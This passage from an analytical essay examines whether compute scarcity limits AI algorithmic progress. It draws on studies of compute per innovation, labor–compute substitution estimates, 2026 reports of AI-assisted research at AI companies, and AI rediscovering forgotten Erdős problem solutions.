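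The error in Kaplan's rule was harder to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction came late partly because the error mattered little until training runs became enormous, and partly because finding it took many expensive runs. An AI researcher with unlimited ideas but little compute might also have missed it.

### The compute behind individual innovations

Researchers can add up the compute that an innovation used instead of measuring lags. Barnett did this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) to find out whether compute limits would slow the development of better algorithms. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

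About half the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, or with only eight H100 chips. The Transformer needed hardware about one ninetieth as fast as those eight chips. Nine innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

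However, the number of operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine negligible cases. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments almost doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. The list also includes work published years before GPT-2, when few researchers could have exceeded the limit anyway. The share of older innovations that fit under the limit is therefore weak evidence of what new ones will need.

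Barnett also had to decide where an innovation begins and ends. His estimates leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and most later tests at larger scale. In the terms used for backpropagation, he measured the compute used for a first demonstration, not the compute used to find a usable recipe. Finding that recipe can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

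Counting innovations equally also ignores how much they differ in importance. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two changes produced most of the gains, so a compute limit that blocked only one of the 36 innovations could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which one it blocked.

### Can researchers replace compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether AI companies can make up for a lack of compute with more research labor. A larger or better team might design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing company will increase its compute per worker by σ percent.

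Whitfill and Wu combined compute K and labor L into a single measure of research effort. If both count equally, the formula is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how much research effort would grow if labor increased and compute stayed the same, starting from one unit of each.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
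| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, labor and compute are complements, and fixed compute limits research effort however many AI researchers a company has. That limit can still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with the value in the third row, unlimited superintelligent labor would make software progress about 30 times faster.

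To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Their first model counted all research compute and gave σ = 2.58, which means labor can readily replace compute. Their second model counted the experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, and gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

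The results differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive even as each unit of calculation became cheaper every year.

The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, which makes it hard to learn how companies trade experiments against staff. The ratio is also doubtful. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on evidence from the stock market listings of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. If final runs are a minority of the total, research may use much more than a third as much compute as training, although the two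 studies may define research and training compute differently.

### What happened when AI joined the research

By 2026 AI companies could observe some of this directly. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March, and 26 percent in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day of human work.

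OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company's compute had grown significantly too, so AI labor may not explain the increase. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

In August, OpenAI limited where staff could run its Astra model for safety reasons, and the reinforcement learning compute allocated to that class of models fell by 59 percent in a week. Allocations to other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as we would expect if compute were scarce. This doesn't show how valuable those other uses were, and one week at one company is a small sample.

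*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several ways a shortage of compute could slow research. Companies need compute to run experiments, to train the final model and to run the AI researchers themselves. The first two needs have clear counterparts in the history of neural networks. Cireşan's group needed a graphics card to explore deep networks, and AlexNet needed more computing for a single training run than earlier machines could provide. The third need is new because AI researchers, unlike human ones, use compute to think, so they may compete with their own experiments for the same chips.

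### Finding forgotten results

AI could also shorten delays caused by neglect. The best evidence is from mathematics. GPT-5 found existing solutions, buried in the literature, to ten Paul Erdős problems listed as open on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. An OpenAI vice president had announced in October 2025 that the model had solved the problems. Bloom said that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper solving the problem.

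Although the announcement was wrong, the ability to find existing solutions is useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke (2025) write that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved after October 2025, mostly through literature searches.

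AI systems also rediscover results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reproduces a count of 25 cases in which AI worked largely alone and people later found comparable work in the literature. Other solutions appear to be new. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a volunteer who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving could not find one for problem 728.

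Rediscovery could waste much of a large AI workforce's time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that repeating research is mostly worthless, because one copy of an idea is enough. Backpropagation is a partial exception, since Rumelhart's rediscovery reached people who had never heard of Linnainmaa. AI researchers with a good shared search tool would have less need for such repeats.

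A tool like this might have helped in 1980. If someone had described the problem of finding a network's gradient with little computation, the tool could have matched it to Linnainmaa's paper despite the different subject and vocabulary. It would have helped Hinton less, because he knew the method and thought it would fail. Someone who finds a forgotten training method still has to test it in experiments, whereas a forgotten proof only has to be checked.

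We also cannot just subtract the years of neglect from the lag. Even if researchers had found Linnainmaa's thesis at once, they would still have needed faster computers and labelled images to build networks that recognized ordinary photographs. Better literature searches would have brought the small demonstrations forward by much more than AlexNet.

### Can three famous cases inform a forecast?

The history is useful because the outcomes are known and people can rerun the old methods on new machines, as Karpathy did, to separate the effect of hardware from that of the recipe. The cases also show that a shortage of compute can matter at one stage and not at another. The forget gate needed an insight into why a cell failed, while AlexNet could not have run on a 1989 workstation. A forecast that treats all research as equally dependent on compute is therefore probably wrong.

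But three successful methods are a poor basis for estimating a rate. Because the sample leaves out methods that looked promising and then failed, we can't use it to estimate how often small experiments mislead researchers. The researchers were also few and often isolated, whereas a modern company can put thousands of AI agents on one problem. If those agents are much better at choosing experiments, the old relationship between compute and progress may not hold.

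The newer evidence has a similar weakness. Using an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculated that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, compared with every 7 months as they grew. This suggests that fixed compute slows progress without stopping it. But Forethought adds that larger computers may make new kinds of improvement possible. If so, the past is a weaker guide, and a future explosion could be more likely than these figures imply.

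The lags are more useful for identifying possible obstacles than for predicting how fast AI will overcome them. To predict that speed, companies could run experiments on the research process. Epoch AI suggests studying how a shortage of compute affects software progress. A company could give similar teams the same AI assistance but different amounts of compute, then test their best ideas at full scale. If the teams with less compute found equally good improvements, better research would have made up for the missing experiments.
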